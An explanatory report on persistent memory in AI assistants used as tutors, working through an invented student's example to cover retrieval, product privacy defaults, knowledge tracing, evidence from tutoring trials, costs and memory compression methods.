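# Persistent memory in AI assistants for learners: technical limits, privacy law and selective retention

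## What does it mean for an AI assistant to remember a learner?

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant's software stores in one conversation and supplies to its language model in later ones. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chat applications built on such models, and all three now have persistent memory. Students use these assistants, as well as products made specially for schools, as tutors. A tutor is more useful over months if it can take account of what a student already knows, keeps getting wrong and finds helpful.

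Maya, an invented student aged 12, makes the quantities concrete. She has three algebra sessions a week with an AI tutor, for 40 weeks. A session is one continuous conversation, after which the model itself retains nothing. Each of hers runs to about 6,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word, so her year comes to 3 × 40 × 6,000 = 720,000 tokens, or roughly 540,000 words. That full record of questions, answers, errors and remarks is her learner history, and five things in it matter here:

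- She makes a recurring sign error. Expanding −2(x − 3), she writes −2x − 6 where the answer is −2x + 6.
- She has mastered a skill, solving one-step equations such as x + 7 = 12, and needs no more practice at it.
- She prefers diagrams to explanations in words.
- She mentions a diagnosis of ADHD while asking for shorter exercises.
- She remarks that her parents are divorcing, to explain why she did no practice that week.

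The first three are clearly relevant to tutoring. The divorce explains one bad week and probably won't affect the learner's algebra a month later. The diagnosis is harder to classify because it is medical information about a child and also a good reason to set shorter exercises.

### What the model keeps and what the application keeps

Loomba and Leong (2026) distinguish three meanings of "memory" in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen. The first is what the model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The second is the text available to the model during the current exchange. The third is whatever the application retains for future use. Maya's tutor can do algebra because of the first, but any information it has about Maya comes from the other two, because a conversation almost never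 changes the parameters.

Companies may later use conversations to train new models. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a setting that allows the company to train on both chats and remembered information from personal accounts. But this training is separate from memory, and nobody could rely on it to help an assistant recall a particular sign error a child made.

Even within a session, the model starts from nothing at every turn. When Maya types her first message, the application sends it to the model with the tutor's standing instructions, and the model returns a reply. When she types a second message, the application resends the instructions and the first message, along with the reply and the new message. By the end of the session it is resending close to 6,000 tokens. Some applications send a summary of the earlier turns to save space. A model's context window is the most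 text it can read at once, counted in tokens. Loomba and Leong cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who likened the model's condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person cannot form new memories.

When Maya opens a new session on Thursday, the block of text includes information about Tuesday only if the application adds it. The application might insert a line such as "Often loses the sign when expanding brackets after a minus; prefers diagrams." The model processes this line like any other text, so the tutor appears to remember her, even if the line is false. Each stored item, whether a fact, a summary or a preference, is a memory entry.

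*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 partly by whether the memory is stored inside the model, in its parameters or temporary internal states, or outside it, in text records and searchable indexes. The consumer assistants store their entries outside. As Loomba and Leong point out, information stored this way can look much like an ordinary database of personal information. The usual duties of access, correction and deletion may then apply to it. Information about Maya held in a model's parameters could not be deleted as a separate entry.

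### Choosing what to hand back

The simplest way to give an assistant memory would be to send the model everything. A context window of a million tokens, which several companies now offer, would hold Maya's first year but overflow in the sixteenth teaching week of her second. Even when everything fits, models can fail to use information in the middle of a long input. Huang and colleagues treat a single user's long-term history as one of the cases that are too large for a prompt alone.

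So the application has to select. Retrieval is the step of choosing which stored entries to place in the context window for the present question, and it commonly relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The application computes one for every entry when it stores it, computes another for the new question, and compares them. A usual measure is the cosine similarity,

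cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Maya asks for help with 5 − 2(x − 3), and her question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The entry about her sign error has (0.8, 0.6), and the entry about her parents' divorce has (0.96, −0.28). All three embeddings have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Maya's question scores 0.96 with the sign error and 0.35 with the divorce. The application puts the sign error entry into the context window, even though her question didn't mention signs, and leaves out the entry about the divorce.

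Similarity is only a proxy for relevance, though. A preference for diagrams is relevant to nearly every question Maya asks but resembles almost none of them, so it works better for a tutor to include that entry every time than to search for it. Retrieval also can't find anything the application hasn't stored. Loomba and Leong say the main difference between memory and a plain document search is that a memory system must also determine what to save, how it relates to existing entries, and what to do when an old entry is no longer true.

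For a tutor, the most useful thing to store may be a learner model rather than a remark. A learner model is a compact estimate, drawn from the history, of what a learner knows, misunderstands and prefers. Maya's might give a high probability that she can solve one-step equations and a low probability that she can expand a bracket after a minus sign. Both probabilities would change as she answered more questions. Estimating them from right and wrong answers is called knowledge tracing. The consumer assistants were not designed around anything like a learner model.

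### Two designs in consumer assistants

Memory in AI assistants takes two common forms. In one, the application keeps a list of saved entries that the user can read and delete. It adds an entry when the user asks it to or when it picks something up from the conversation. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a kindergarten teacher with 25 students who prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities. ChatGPT then uses this information when it drafts lesson plans.

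A list is easy to inspect, but it tends to miss whatever nobody states. OpenAI concedes in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 account of how the feature developed, that saved memories depended on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip, and that they went stale. That is a serious weakness in a tutor, because Maya may well say that she likes diagrams but will not mention that she drops minus signs, which she would stop doing if she noticed.

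The other form is reference to past chats, where the application draws on the stored conversations themselves. It can search them, as Claude did at first. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* contrasted Claude, which searched when the user asked and kept no profile, with ChatGPT. The application can also process past chats in the background and write its own synthesis, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". The synthesis can include a pattern that no single message contains, and the application can update it over time, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one.

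A synthesis of this kind consists of derived records, which are summaries and inferences that software computes from what a person said. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's summary is divided into categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education. Gaertner (2026) objects to the phrase "being known" in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market these features. He argues that a friend forgets and checks in, whereas a log does neither and holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". For example, Maya might say "I didn't practise this week" and the system might record "low motivation".

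The two forms have since become less distinct. Claude now has an editable list that the software mostly writes itself, and ChatGPT's newer memory is a running summary that users can correct.

### Dates and present defaults

ChatGPT had the feature first. OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small share of users on 13 February 2024, dates the launch to April 2024, and extended the feature to free accounts that September. On 10 April 2025 it let ChatGPT refer to all past conversations for paying subscribers, and on 3 June 2025 it began giving free users a lighter version with short-term continuity. The rebuilt background synthesis followed in June 2026, starting with paying users in the United States. Popular Science describes ChatGPT's memories as on by default, which is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 reference to people who had "already opted out".

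Google gave Gemini a list called Saved info in November 2024. In February 2025, 9to5Google (2025) reported that paying subscribers could also have it draw on earlier chats. In August 2025, Google had the app learn from past conversations without being asked, with the setting on by default in the countries that received it (Google, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). Free users outside Europe began to get past-chat memory in February 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026). In March 2026, Google renamed the feature "memory" and let people import their chat histories from rival assistants (Google, *Make the switch*). It came to Britain in April 2026, again on by default (Google, *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). Yet the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists Memory among the features for which the company relies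 on the user's consent under EU and UK law, and it is not obvious how a person consents to a setting that is on by default.

Anthropic was last, adding chat search on request in August 2025. According to a Syracuse University guide, automatic memory reached all Claude users, including those on free plans, in March 2026. Claude now saves entries during the conversation, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the result as a list of short files, one per topic. According to Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans, free and paid, and for members of most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026. Members of older organisations each have to turn it on, and it is also off by default in Claude for Teachers organisations.

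The companies differ most on sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some items, including government ID numbers and immigration status. When Gemini's Memory is on, Google may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalise answers. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unprompted, and it warns on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. An adult who mentioned an ADHD diagnosis to all three could expect Claude to leave it out by default, but could not count on Gemini or ChatGPT to do so. It is less clear whether Claude would store a divorce. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics does not name divorce but ends with "other similar areas", and Claude does remember the people in a user's life.

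These settings apply to general-purpose products, and the terms differ for young people. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, the saved list is unavailable to users under 18, and OpenAI lets a parent manage memory on a linked teenager's account. A company that builds a tutor for 12-year-olds on top of one of these models typically has to design its own memory and decide what to keep about Maya.

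### Two obstacles

That company faces two obstacles. It must compress 720,000 tokens a year into a few thousand without losing the line about the minus sign, and it cannot be sure in advance which lines will matter. It must also do this with personal data about a child, which the law restricts. If the tutor forgets, Maya repeats exercises she mastered in October and explains again that she wants a diagram. At five minutes a session, that takes ten hours over the year, and the sign error may also go uncorrected. If the tutor keeps everything, then by June the company holds a profile of a 12-year-old that combines her mistakes, her diagnosis and her parents' separation. Some of it is guesswork by software, and anyone who gains access to the account or the database can read it. An easy remedy for one problem tends to worsen the other, since storing every session enlarges the profile and deleting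 freely may remove the record of the sign error.

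## What does a tutor need to remember, and does remembering improve learning?

To fit Maya's 720,000 tokens into a small record, a tutor needs a rule for what to drop. Long before language models, designers of tutoring software usually handled this problem with knowledge tracing, which drops nearly everything except the mastery estimates. Albert Corbett and John Anderson set out the best-known version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in their 1995 paper *Knowledge Tracing*.

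### One number per skill

The method assumes that a student either has mastered a skill or has not. Nobody can observe this directly, so the program estimates the probability L that Maya has mastered the skill. It also uses three rates, which designers usually estimate from other students' answers. The slip rate s is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill gets an exercise wrong. The guess rate g is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it gets the exercise right. The learning rate t is the chance that a student who hadn't mastered the skill before the exercise has mastered it afterward.

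When Maya answers, the program first revises L by Bayes' rule:

after a right answer, P = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

after a wrong answer, P = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

It then allows for what she may have learned from the exercise:

new L = P + (1 − P)t

Suppose the skill is expanding a bracket after a minus sign, with L = 0.40, s = 0.10, g = 0.20 and t = 0.15. If Maya answers correctly, P = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.79. If she answers wrongly, P = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08, and the learning step raises it to 0.22.

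A second right answer would take her from 0.79 to 0.95, a common threshold for moving a student on. Recent answers also count for more. She would end at 0.62 after a wrong answer and then a right one, but at 0.42 if the order were reversed.

Once the program has the new L, it no longer needs the answer that produced it. If Maya's course covers 60 skills, the program can store her whole year as 60 numbers, none of which reveals her diagnosis or her parents' divorce. Compressing the record this much also discards three useful things.

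The first is forgetting. In the standard form of the model, a student can master a skill but never lose it. If Maya's estimate is 0.95 in June, it is still 0.95 in September, after a summer without algebra. Later variants add a forgetting rate.

The model also does not record why an answer was wrong. If Maya expands −2(x − 3) as −2x − 6, the program records a wrong answer, just as it would if she had left the line blank. A designer can work around this by defining a narrower skill, such as multiplying two negative numbers, but only for errors that somebody anticipated.

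Finally, a preference such as Maya's liking for diagrams can't be recorded this way, because it isn't a skill and can't be expressed as a sequence of right and wrong answers.

### Learner models in language-model tutors

A language model can read and write notes in ordinary sentences, so a tutor built on one can keep some of what knowledge tracing loses. Recent systems do this in quite different ways.

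*TutorLLM* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps knowledge tracing and passes its output to a language model. Its browser extension runs a neural network that predicts a student's next answer from their past answers and from estimates of skill mastery, general ability and question difficulty. A second component collects text from the course page, including video captions. GPT-4 uses the student's weak areas and the relevant course text to answer questions and recommend further study.

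Li and colleagues tested TutorLLM with 30 first-year undergraduates at the University of Southampton, who studied linear algebra for two weeks. They were randomly assigned to use ordinary ChatGPT, TutorLLM, or each for a week. Average scores over 15 tests were 71.97 with ChatGPT, 72.81 with the mixture and 74.48 with TutorLLM. The abstract reports a 5% increase in quiz scores, but the gap between 71.97 and 74.48 is about 3.5%, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.462). If the tools were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large nearly half the time. Even a significant difference would have left the role of memory uncertain, because TutorLLM also supplied course text and recommended exercises that the ChatGPT group did not get.

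*AgentTutor* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a richer learner model. It splits a course into small goals at six levels, from recalling facts to creating something new. It asks questions about each goal and scores the learner from 0 to 1, using a weighted average of ratings for qualities such as accuracy and understanding. The learner also fills in a profile with goals, study materials and preferred teaching style, where Maya could ask for diagrams. The tutor stores earlier results and teaching experiences in a searchable database, which it consults when planning the next lesson.

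The main test of this system used an older model, GPT-3.5, as the student instead of a person. Liu and colleagues measured how often its code passed all the checks on the first attempt in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Removing the memory module lowered the score from 92.7% to 85.3%, or by 7.4 percentage points, and removing the module that searches the web for teaching material lowered it by 19.8 points. GPT-3.5's parameters did not change during these lessons, so a higher score means that the tutor gave it more useful text. This is some evidence that the memory module retrieves relevant material, but very little evidence about whether a child would retain the lesson. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated learners limits how far their findings generalise.

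DeepTutor stores the most detail about how a student goes wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTutor*, criticise earlier systems for tracking coarse inventories of skills instead of the reasoning behind errors. Their system records each completed tutoring interaction as a tree with three levels:

- The top level holds the student's request and a summary of the session.
- The middle level holds the steps into which the tutor divided the task.
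- The bottom level holds the detailed record of each step, including the evidence the tutor used and the results of its checks.

Every item in the tree has an embedding, so the software can search all past sessions by meaning. After each session, three language-model programs search earlier trees for related episodes and update the student's profile. The first part of the profile summarises topics and performance. The second lists recurring confusions and gaps, each backed by evidence and marked active or resolved. The third contains notes on how to teach the student. When Maya returns, the planning step receives the first two parts and the step that writes the explanation receives the third.

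So after a few sessions Maya's profile might record that she gets the sign wrong when expanding brackets after a minus, and later mark that problem as resolved. Knowledge tracing can't represent this unless a designer has defined the skill in advance. But DeepTutor's memory keeps growing because it adds a tree for every interaction, whereas sixty mastery estimates remain sixty numbers however long Maya studies. A tree that stores what she typed may well include her remark about the divorce.

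Zhao and colleagues tested DeepTutor on 270 tasks with 90 simulated students. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the students and also powered the tutors, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. DeepTutor averaged 3.91, against 3.53 for a plain tutor with the same model and course materials. Removing the learner memory most reduced the scores for personalisation and for how well practice questions fitted the student's weaknesses, as expected if the memory works. But the full system beat the plain tutor by only 0.35 and 0.15 points on these two scores, and its largest advantage, 0.92 points, was for vivid presentation. Human raters who compared 45 sessions tended to agree with the automated judge about where DeepTutor was stronger. They also judged the quality of the tutoring, and the study did not measure learning in people.

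*LOOM* (Cui, Pu and Grossman, 2025) starts from a person's everyday conversations with an AI assistant, whether or not they were meant as study. A language model reduces each conversation to one statement of what the user was asking about, with a topic and an estimated difficulty. The system then proposes a course of three or four modules with quizzes and records completed modules in a "learner memory graph". In the prototype, this graph has only two levels, which link broad goals such as "Machine Learning" to courses, and it does not map which concepts depend on which others. Cui and colleagues plan to add prerequisite concepts and misconceptions to the course plans.

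Ten of their colleagues and professional contacts used LOOM for two days and then filled in a survey. Most found the lessons useful and connected to their earlier chats, but views on accuracy, length and repetition were mixed. The study did not measure learning. Cui and colleagues also report that the graph can overstate what someone knows after a single exchange, which matters for any tutor that infers knowledge from conversation. For example, a person who fixes a spreadsheet formula once with an assistant's help hasn't necessarily learned how to write one.

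### The same question with and without memory

*Memory-Based vs. Context-Only Conditioning Produces Distinct Behavioral Patterns in Stateful Personalization* (Park, Medhat and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of memory. The study took 50 of the 8,838 questions that students had asked an AI assistant in graduate computer science courses at Georgia Tech. A language model wrote advice for the teacher about each question under two conditions. It received only the question in the first, and in the second it also received a summary of the student's earlier interactions and a teaching tactic. The summary included a label such as "Help Seekers" and scores for needs such as engagement, and the tactic was chosen from those scores.

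They measured how closely the advice followed the question. For each question, they calculated how its embedding differed from the class average, did the same for the advice, and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.689 without memory and 0.578 with it, a statistically significant fall. With memory, the system could also give different advice about two students who had asked the same question. In one example, it suggested clarifying the goal of the task for a student who mainly needed engagement, and giving feedback on accuracy to another whose main need was performance.

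So memory changed the output, but it isn't clear whether it improved it. Adding any text to a prompt is likely to pull the answer away from the question, and Park and colleagues did not test irrelevant or mistaken student records for comparison. Five teaching fellows rated the system's usefulness above 4 out of 5 on average, but Park and colleagues explicitly decline to infer any benefit for learning.

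### The Khanmigo trial

The largest trial covered here, reported in Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy offers alongside its exercises and videos. It ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students who were behind in mathematics attended daily remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching and other software. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but was set up not to give answers.

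The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. The estimate for the two years together was 0.062 and only marginally significant. For students who took part throughout the second year, the implied effect was 0.14. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Human tutoring programmes have a larger average effect, about 0.3, but this programme cost only about $15 per student per year.

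The AI tutor probably did not produce the gain. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the benefit per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Students who became proficient in more skills made more progress, but the number of chats with Khanmigo had almost no association with progress once those skills were taken into account. That comparison is observational because students were not randomly assigned to chat more.

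The trial did not test whether remembering earlier conversations helps. Oreopoulos and Low list "memory of the student" among richer features that might or might not increase engagement, which suggests that the Khanmigo they studied had little or none. But Khan Academy did import each student's latest score on a standard test, use it to choose exercises at the right level, and track the skills the student had mastered. If any memory contributed to the gain, it was probably this record of skills.

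The messages contained little that a conversational memory could have used. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Bare answers, such as a number or a short phrase, made up 39.4% of messages. Another 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, 12.6% were minimal replies such as "idk", and 9.3% were off-task. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students in the programme averaged 2.7 chats a week in the second year, with about four messages in each, which works out at one or two messages a week with any mathematical thinking in them.

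Short answers can still be informative. Maya's "−2x − 6" is enough to reveal the sign error. Exercise records contain even more information. The 563 students in the message analysis made mistakes in 56,362 exercise sessions, or about 100 each, so a tutor could learn a good deal about their errors without any conversation. Learning that a student prefers diagrams would be much harder, and the tutor would probably have to ask.

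### What education products keep

Khan Academy keeps students' conversations. According to one of its help pages, students using the redesigned site can look up past Khanmigo chats from any date and see the title, lesson, number of messages and time of each. The organisation also retains enough detail for Oreopoulos and Low, under a data-sharing agreement, to match individual messages to exercise attempts from August 2025 to May 2026.

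A tutoring service can save a chat for the student to reread without giving it to the model in later sessions. In an undated request on Khan Academy's support site, *Khanmigo should store chat history between sessions, currently it refreshes to blank*, a user asked for the chat to persist for at least a whole lesson so students could refer back to earlier guidance. The request may describe an older version of Khanmigo. If Khanmigo still starts each conversation without the earlier ones, students bear the privacy risk of a stored history but get little of the tutoring benefit.

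At least one product sold to schools stores entries about a student's interests and knowledge gaps by default, and the tutor can use them in later chats if the school allows it.

### Evidence on memory itself

None of the studies cited here tested how much real learners learned from the same tutor with and without memory across sessions. The positive results for AI tutoring come from comparisons of whole products or of teaching methods. *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (The Context, 2026) reports that eight weeks with Gemini's Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by 0.258 standard deviations over a control group, in a trial with 1,763 students. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard experiment in which an AI tutor roughly doubled learning gains compared with an active-learning class. The experiment covered only two physics lessons, so memory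 of a student's previous months is very unlikely to have caused the gains.

Knowing a student's error may also not be enough. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults who could not set up an equation for the length of a fence. Each attempted three practice problems. After an error, one group saw only the correct answer, another saw a standard explanation, and a third also saw an explanation of their particular mistake. A fourth group answered questions from an AI tutor that guided them towards the answer.

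Participants who received personalised explanations did no better than those who received standard ones. The guided group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than both other groups on questions like those they had practised, but their session took nearly twice as long. The experiment lasted one session and used no stored history, so it is only indirect evidence about memory. But it suggests that an entry about Maya's sign error would help more if the tutor used it to bring back similar problems and worked through them with her until she got them right. Using the entry only to tailor an explanation might achieve little.

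Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that requiring students to get three answers right in a row did not by itself improve their results on a delayed test. Combining that rule with AI help produced the most encouraging results, though the gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised. The rule requires very little memory, since the software only has to count consecutive right answers.

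A trial of memory alone would give two groups the same tutor and exercises for several months, but only one group's tutor would receive entries from earlier sessions. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 15.7/d² students. If memory added 0.05, which would be most of the effect of the whole Khanmigo programme, the trial would need about 6,300 students per group. Adjusting for earlier test scores might reduce that to around 1,900, but assigning whole classes instead of individuals would raise it. With ten students per group, roughly the size of the TutorLLM study, the smallest effect a trial could reliably detect is about 1.25 standard deviations, four times that of human tutoring. Smaller trials could measure more immediate results, such as whether Maya makes the same sign error a month later or how many minutes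 she spends repeating work she has already mastered.

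## How is a long history compressed into a memory of limited size?

A tutor has to work from the text of Maya's sessions to remember the minus sign and the diagrams as well as 60 mastery estimates. In principle, the model could reread all of that text each time she writes, without compressing it.

### Rereading everything

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of a million tokens for each of the company's four current models, which would hold Maya's first year of sessions but not her first two. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, which describes a model from the previous generation, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but limits input to 922,000. Maya would reach that limit about four weeks before she filled Anthropic's window. Three years of sessions come to 2.16 million tokens, more than twice either window.

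Price becomes a problem sooner. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens, so reading the 720,000 tokens of Maya's year once costs $5.76. The application resends the text at every turn, but companies charge less when they can reuse the results of processing the same text shortly before, which is called caching. Cached reading costs $0.20 per million tokens, or 14 cents for Maya's year.

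Suppose she sends 20 messages a session, and the application pays the full price for the first and the cached price for the other 19. Rereading her history then costs $8.50 for a session at the end of the year. The history starts empty and grows by 6,000 tokens a session, so the 120 sessions together cost about $506. The total is about $334 at the rates that Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives for Gemini 4 Carbon from December 2026, and about $167 at those on OpenAI's rate card for GPT-6.2 in business versions of ChatGPT. These sums leave out replies, the current session's text and any charge for writing to the cache. By comparison, the whole Khanmigo programme in Tennessee cost about $15 per student. Supplying a 2,000-token profile instead of the full history would cost less than $3 a year, even with Fable 5.2.

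Evidence also suggests that models use long inputs unevenly. In *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave whole histories to GPT-4.1-Mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered 84.8% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a benchmark built on ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens each, and 66.2% on LongMemEval-S, where histories average 115,000 tokens. The benchmarks contain different questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. The results within LongMemEval-S are more telling. The model correctly answered 91.4% of questions about a fact the user had given in a single session, but only 53.4% of those that required combining several sessions, as a tutor must do to find a recurring error, and 48.1% of those about dates or order.

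*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) compared giving a model the whole conversation with giving it only the ten messages most similar to the question. Retrieval cut the input from about 23,000 tokens per question to about 650. Answers were scored from 0 to 100, mostly by word overlap with the correct answer. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval did better on questions that needed several pieces of evidence (32 against 20) and on questions that the conversation did not answer (84 against 53). The full text did better on open-ended questions (56 against 49) and on a second benchmark, made of real meeting transcripts.

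All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the weakness has probably shrunk in newer ones. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, but this is the company's description of its own product, and staying focused on a task is different from noticing a dropped sign in 15 of 120 sessions. Cost and window size are now stronger reasons to compress than accuracy.

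### Why a short record must lose something

The software writes a memory on Tuesday, before it receives the question Maya will ask on Thursday. Communication complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem, has a standard model of this situation, called the index problem. One party sees a long list of yes/no facts and writes a message. A second party sees only the message and has to answer a question about one of the facts, but the writer doesn't know in advance which one.

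Suppose Maya attempts 1,500 exercises in a year, about a dozen a session, and the memory is meant to record whether she got each one right. Assume for now that each result is as unpredictable as a coin toss and independent of the others. How large must the memory be for a reader to tell, with 90% accuracy, whether she got any given exercise right?

The uncertainty in a yes/no event with probability p, measured in bits, is

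H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Before anyone reads the memory, the uncertainty about each exercise is H(0.5) = 1 bit. If a reader of the memory is wrong only 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most H(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the memory must have supplied at least 0.531 bits about that exercise. Because the exercises are independent, information about one is no help with another, and the requirements add up:

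memory size ≥ (1 − H(0.1)) × 1,500 ≈ 797 bits.

No summarising method can beat this minimum, whatever model it uses. A memory half that size would limit average accuracy to about 79%. The obvious method, recording 1,200 answers exactly and guessing the other 300, averages 90% accuracy but takes 1,200 bits, which is more than the minimum.

797 bits is about 100 bytes, and a 2,000-token profile takes up around 10,000 bytes, so the bound doesn't rule out storing all 1,500 results in the profile as a dense code. But a language model works best with ordinary sentences. One like "On 6 October Maya solved x + 7 = 12 without help" takes about 15 tokens, so about 130 of them would fill the profile. Her history also contains far more than 1,500 facts, since it includes every intermediate step and remark. The minimum memory needed rises in proportion to the number of independent facts, so a memory of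 fixed size will eventually be too small to hold them all.

Real histories compress much better than coin tosses because they are repetitive. If Maya gets 90% of her exercises right, a tutor that always guesses "right" is 90% accurate with no memory. If most of her wrong answers come from the same sign error, the tutor can predict them from one sentence about that error. It can also expect questions about algebra rather than about her exact words from November. Exceptions, such as the one day she got a bracket right by a method nobody had taught her, compress badly.

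The bound also assumes that the reader can't go back to the original. An application that stores the full text on disk can search it after Maya asks her question, and then only the context window is limited. Only some of the methods below discard the original.

### Rolling summaries

The oldest approach is to keep one summary and rewrite it after each session. A language model reads the existing summary and the new conversation and writes a replacement of at most, say, 2,000 tokens. The application then discards the old summary and, in the strict version, the conversation too. Each update takes only about 8,000 tokens of input, no matter how many sessions came before.

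A detail can be lost at any rewrite. If each rewrite has an independent 98% chance of keeping it, something Maya said in the first session has only a 9% chance of still being there after 119 more. Details that come up again can be saved again, so the memory tends to keep frequent topics and lose rare ones. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that consolidation can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still leave a summary that scores well on overall recall.

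In *RPMem*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a rolling summary and other methods with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one benchmark, PrefEval, a user states a preference and many turns later asks a question that depends on it. After 70 intervening turns, the model answered 45.2% of questions correctly with a rolling summary, little better than the 39.8% it got with no history. With LightMem, which extracts separate records from the conversation, it got 79.1%.

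### Lists of facts

Mem0, a widely used memory system first described in 2025, stores a list of separate facts instead of one text. After every exchange, the original version uses a language model to extract candidate facts from the latest messages. The software then searches the list for entries similar to each candidate, and the model decides whether to add the candidate as a new entry, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the candidate contradicts, or do nothing.

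If Maya says in October that she likes diagrams, the system adds an entry. If she repeats it in November, the system does nothing. If she says in January that diagrams slow her down and she'd rather see the steps, the system either updates the entry or deletes it and adds a new one. The system can keep an entry all year without rewriting it if nothing contradicts it, which avoids the main weakness of a rolling summary.

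The list leaves out anything the model failed to extract and the context of what Maya said. An update also erases the earlier version, so after January the tutor has no record that diagrams worked well for three months.

Processing every exchange also uses many tokens. In tests that Li and colleagues ran with GPT-4.1-Mini, Mem0 used 1.52 million tokens to build its memory of an average LoCoMo conversation, about 95 tokens for each token of dialogue. LoCoMo messages are short, and each one triggers model calls that include long instructions. Mem0 then needed fewer tokens per question than the other memory systems whose token use they compared, but answered only 62.9% of questions correctly.

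### Graphs and dates

Some systems avoid overwriting old facts by storing when each one was true. In a graph store, the entries are nodes, such as "Maya" and "expanding brackets after a minus", and the links between them describe relations. A time-stamped link has a start date and, once the fact stops being true, an end date. For example, Maya's link to the sign error might run from 6 October to 20 January. If the tutor is asked in March whether she still makes the error, it can find that she doesn't. If she relapses in April, it can find what helped the first time. Some designs add a second pair of dates for when the system recorded the fact, which can later show what the tutor's memory held on a given day.

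Such a store loses little through updates, but it grows with every change and can only represent relations that the extraction step picked up. The extra structure doesn't always help. A-Mem links its notes and revises the links as new notes arrive. When Terranova and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per question and scored below plain retrieval on all five types of question, although it did better on three of them with a small open model.

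### Moving text in and out of the window

MemGPT (2023) is modeled on computer operating systems, which give programs the appearance of a large memory by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory. When the window is nearly full, the software prompts the model to save anything important, then replaces older messages with a short summary. The full messages go into a store that the model can search by issuing commands, which bring text back into the window.

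Such a system doesn't necessarily lose anything, but something has to prompt the model to search. If Maya asks for help with 5 − 2(x − 3) and the sign error isn't in the context window, nothing in her question suggests searching for it.

The approach has outlasted the program, and many current systems let a model write notes to files and reopen them later. Models also seem to be getting better at using such notes. When Anthropic had two of its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of the older Opus 4.8.

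### Working in segments

LycheeMemory V2 tries to reduce the cost of extraction by working on several exchanges at once. It first has to determine where one topic ends and another begins, and it does this with embeddings rather than a language model. For each new exchange it calculates a surprise score,

s = 1 − max[cos(e, c), cos(e, h)],

where e is the embedding of the new exchange, c is the average embedding of the current segment and h is the embedding of the exchange just before. Suppose Maya and her tutor have been expanding brackets, and both c and h are (0.6, 0.8). Another exercise on signs, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), has a surprise score of 0.04. Her remark about the divorce, at (0.96, −0.28), scores 0.65 and would probably start a new segment. The software also takes into account how much the new exchange would weaken the segment's coherence and how long the segment already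 is.

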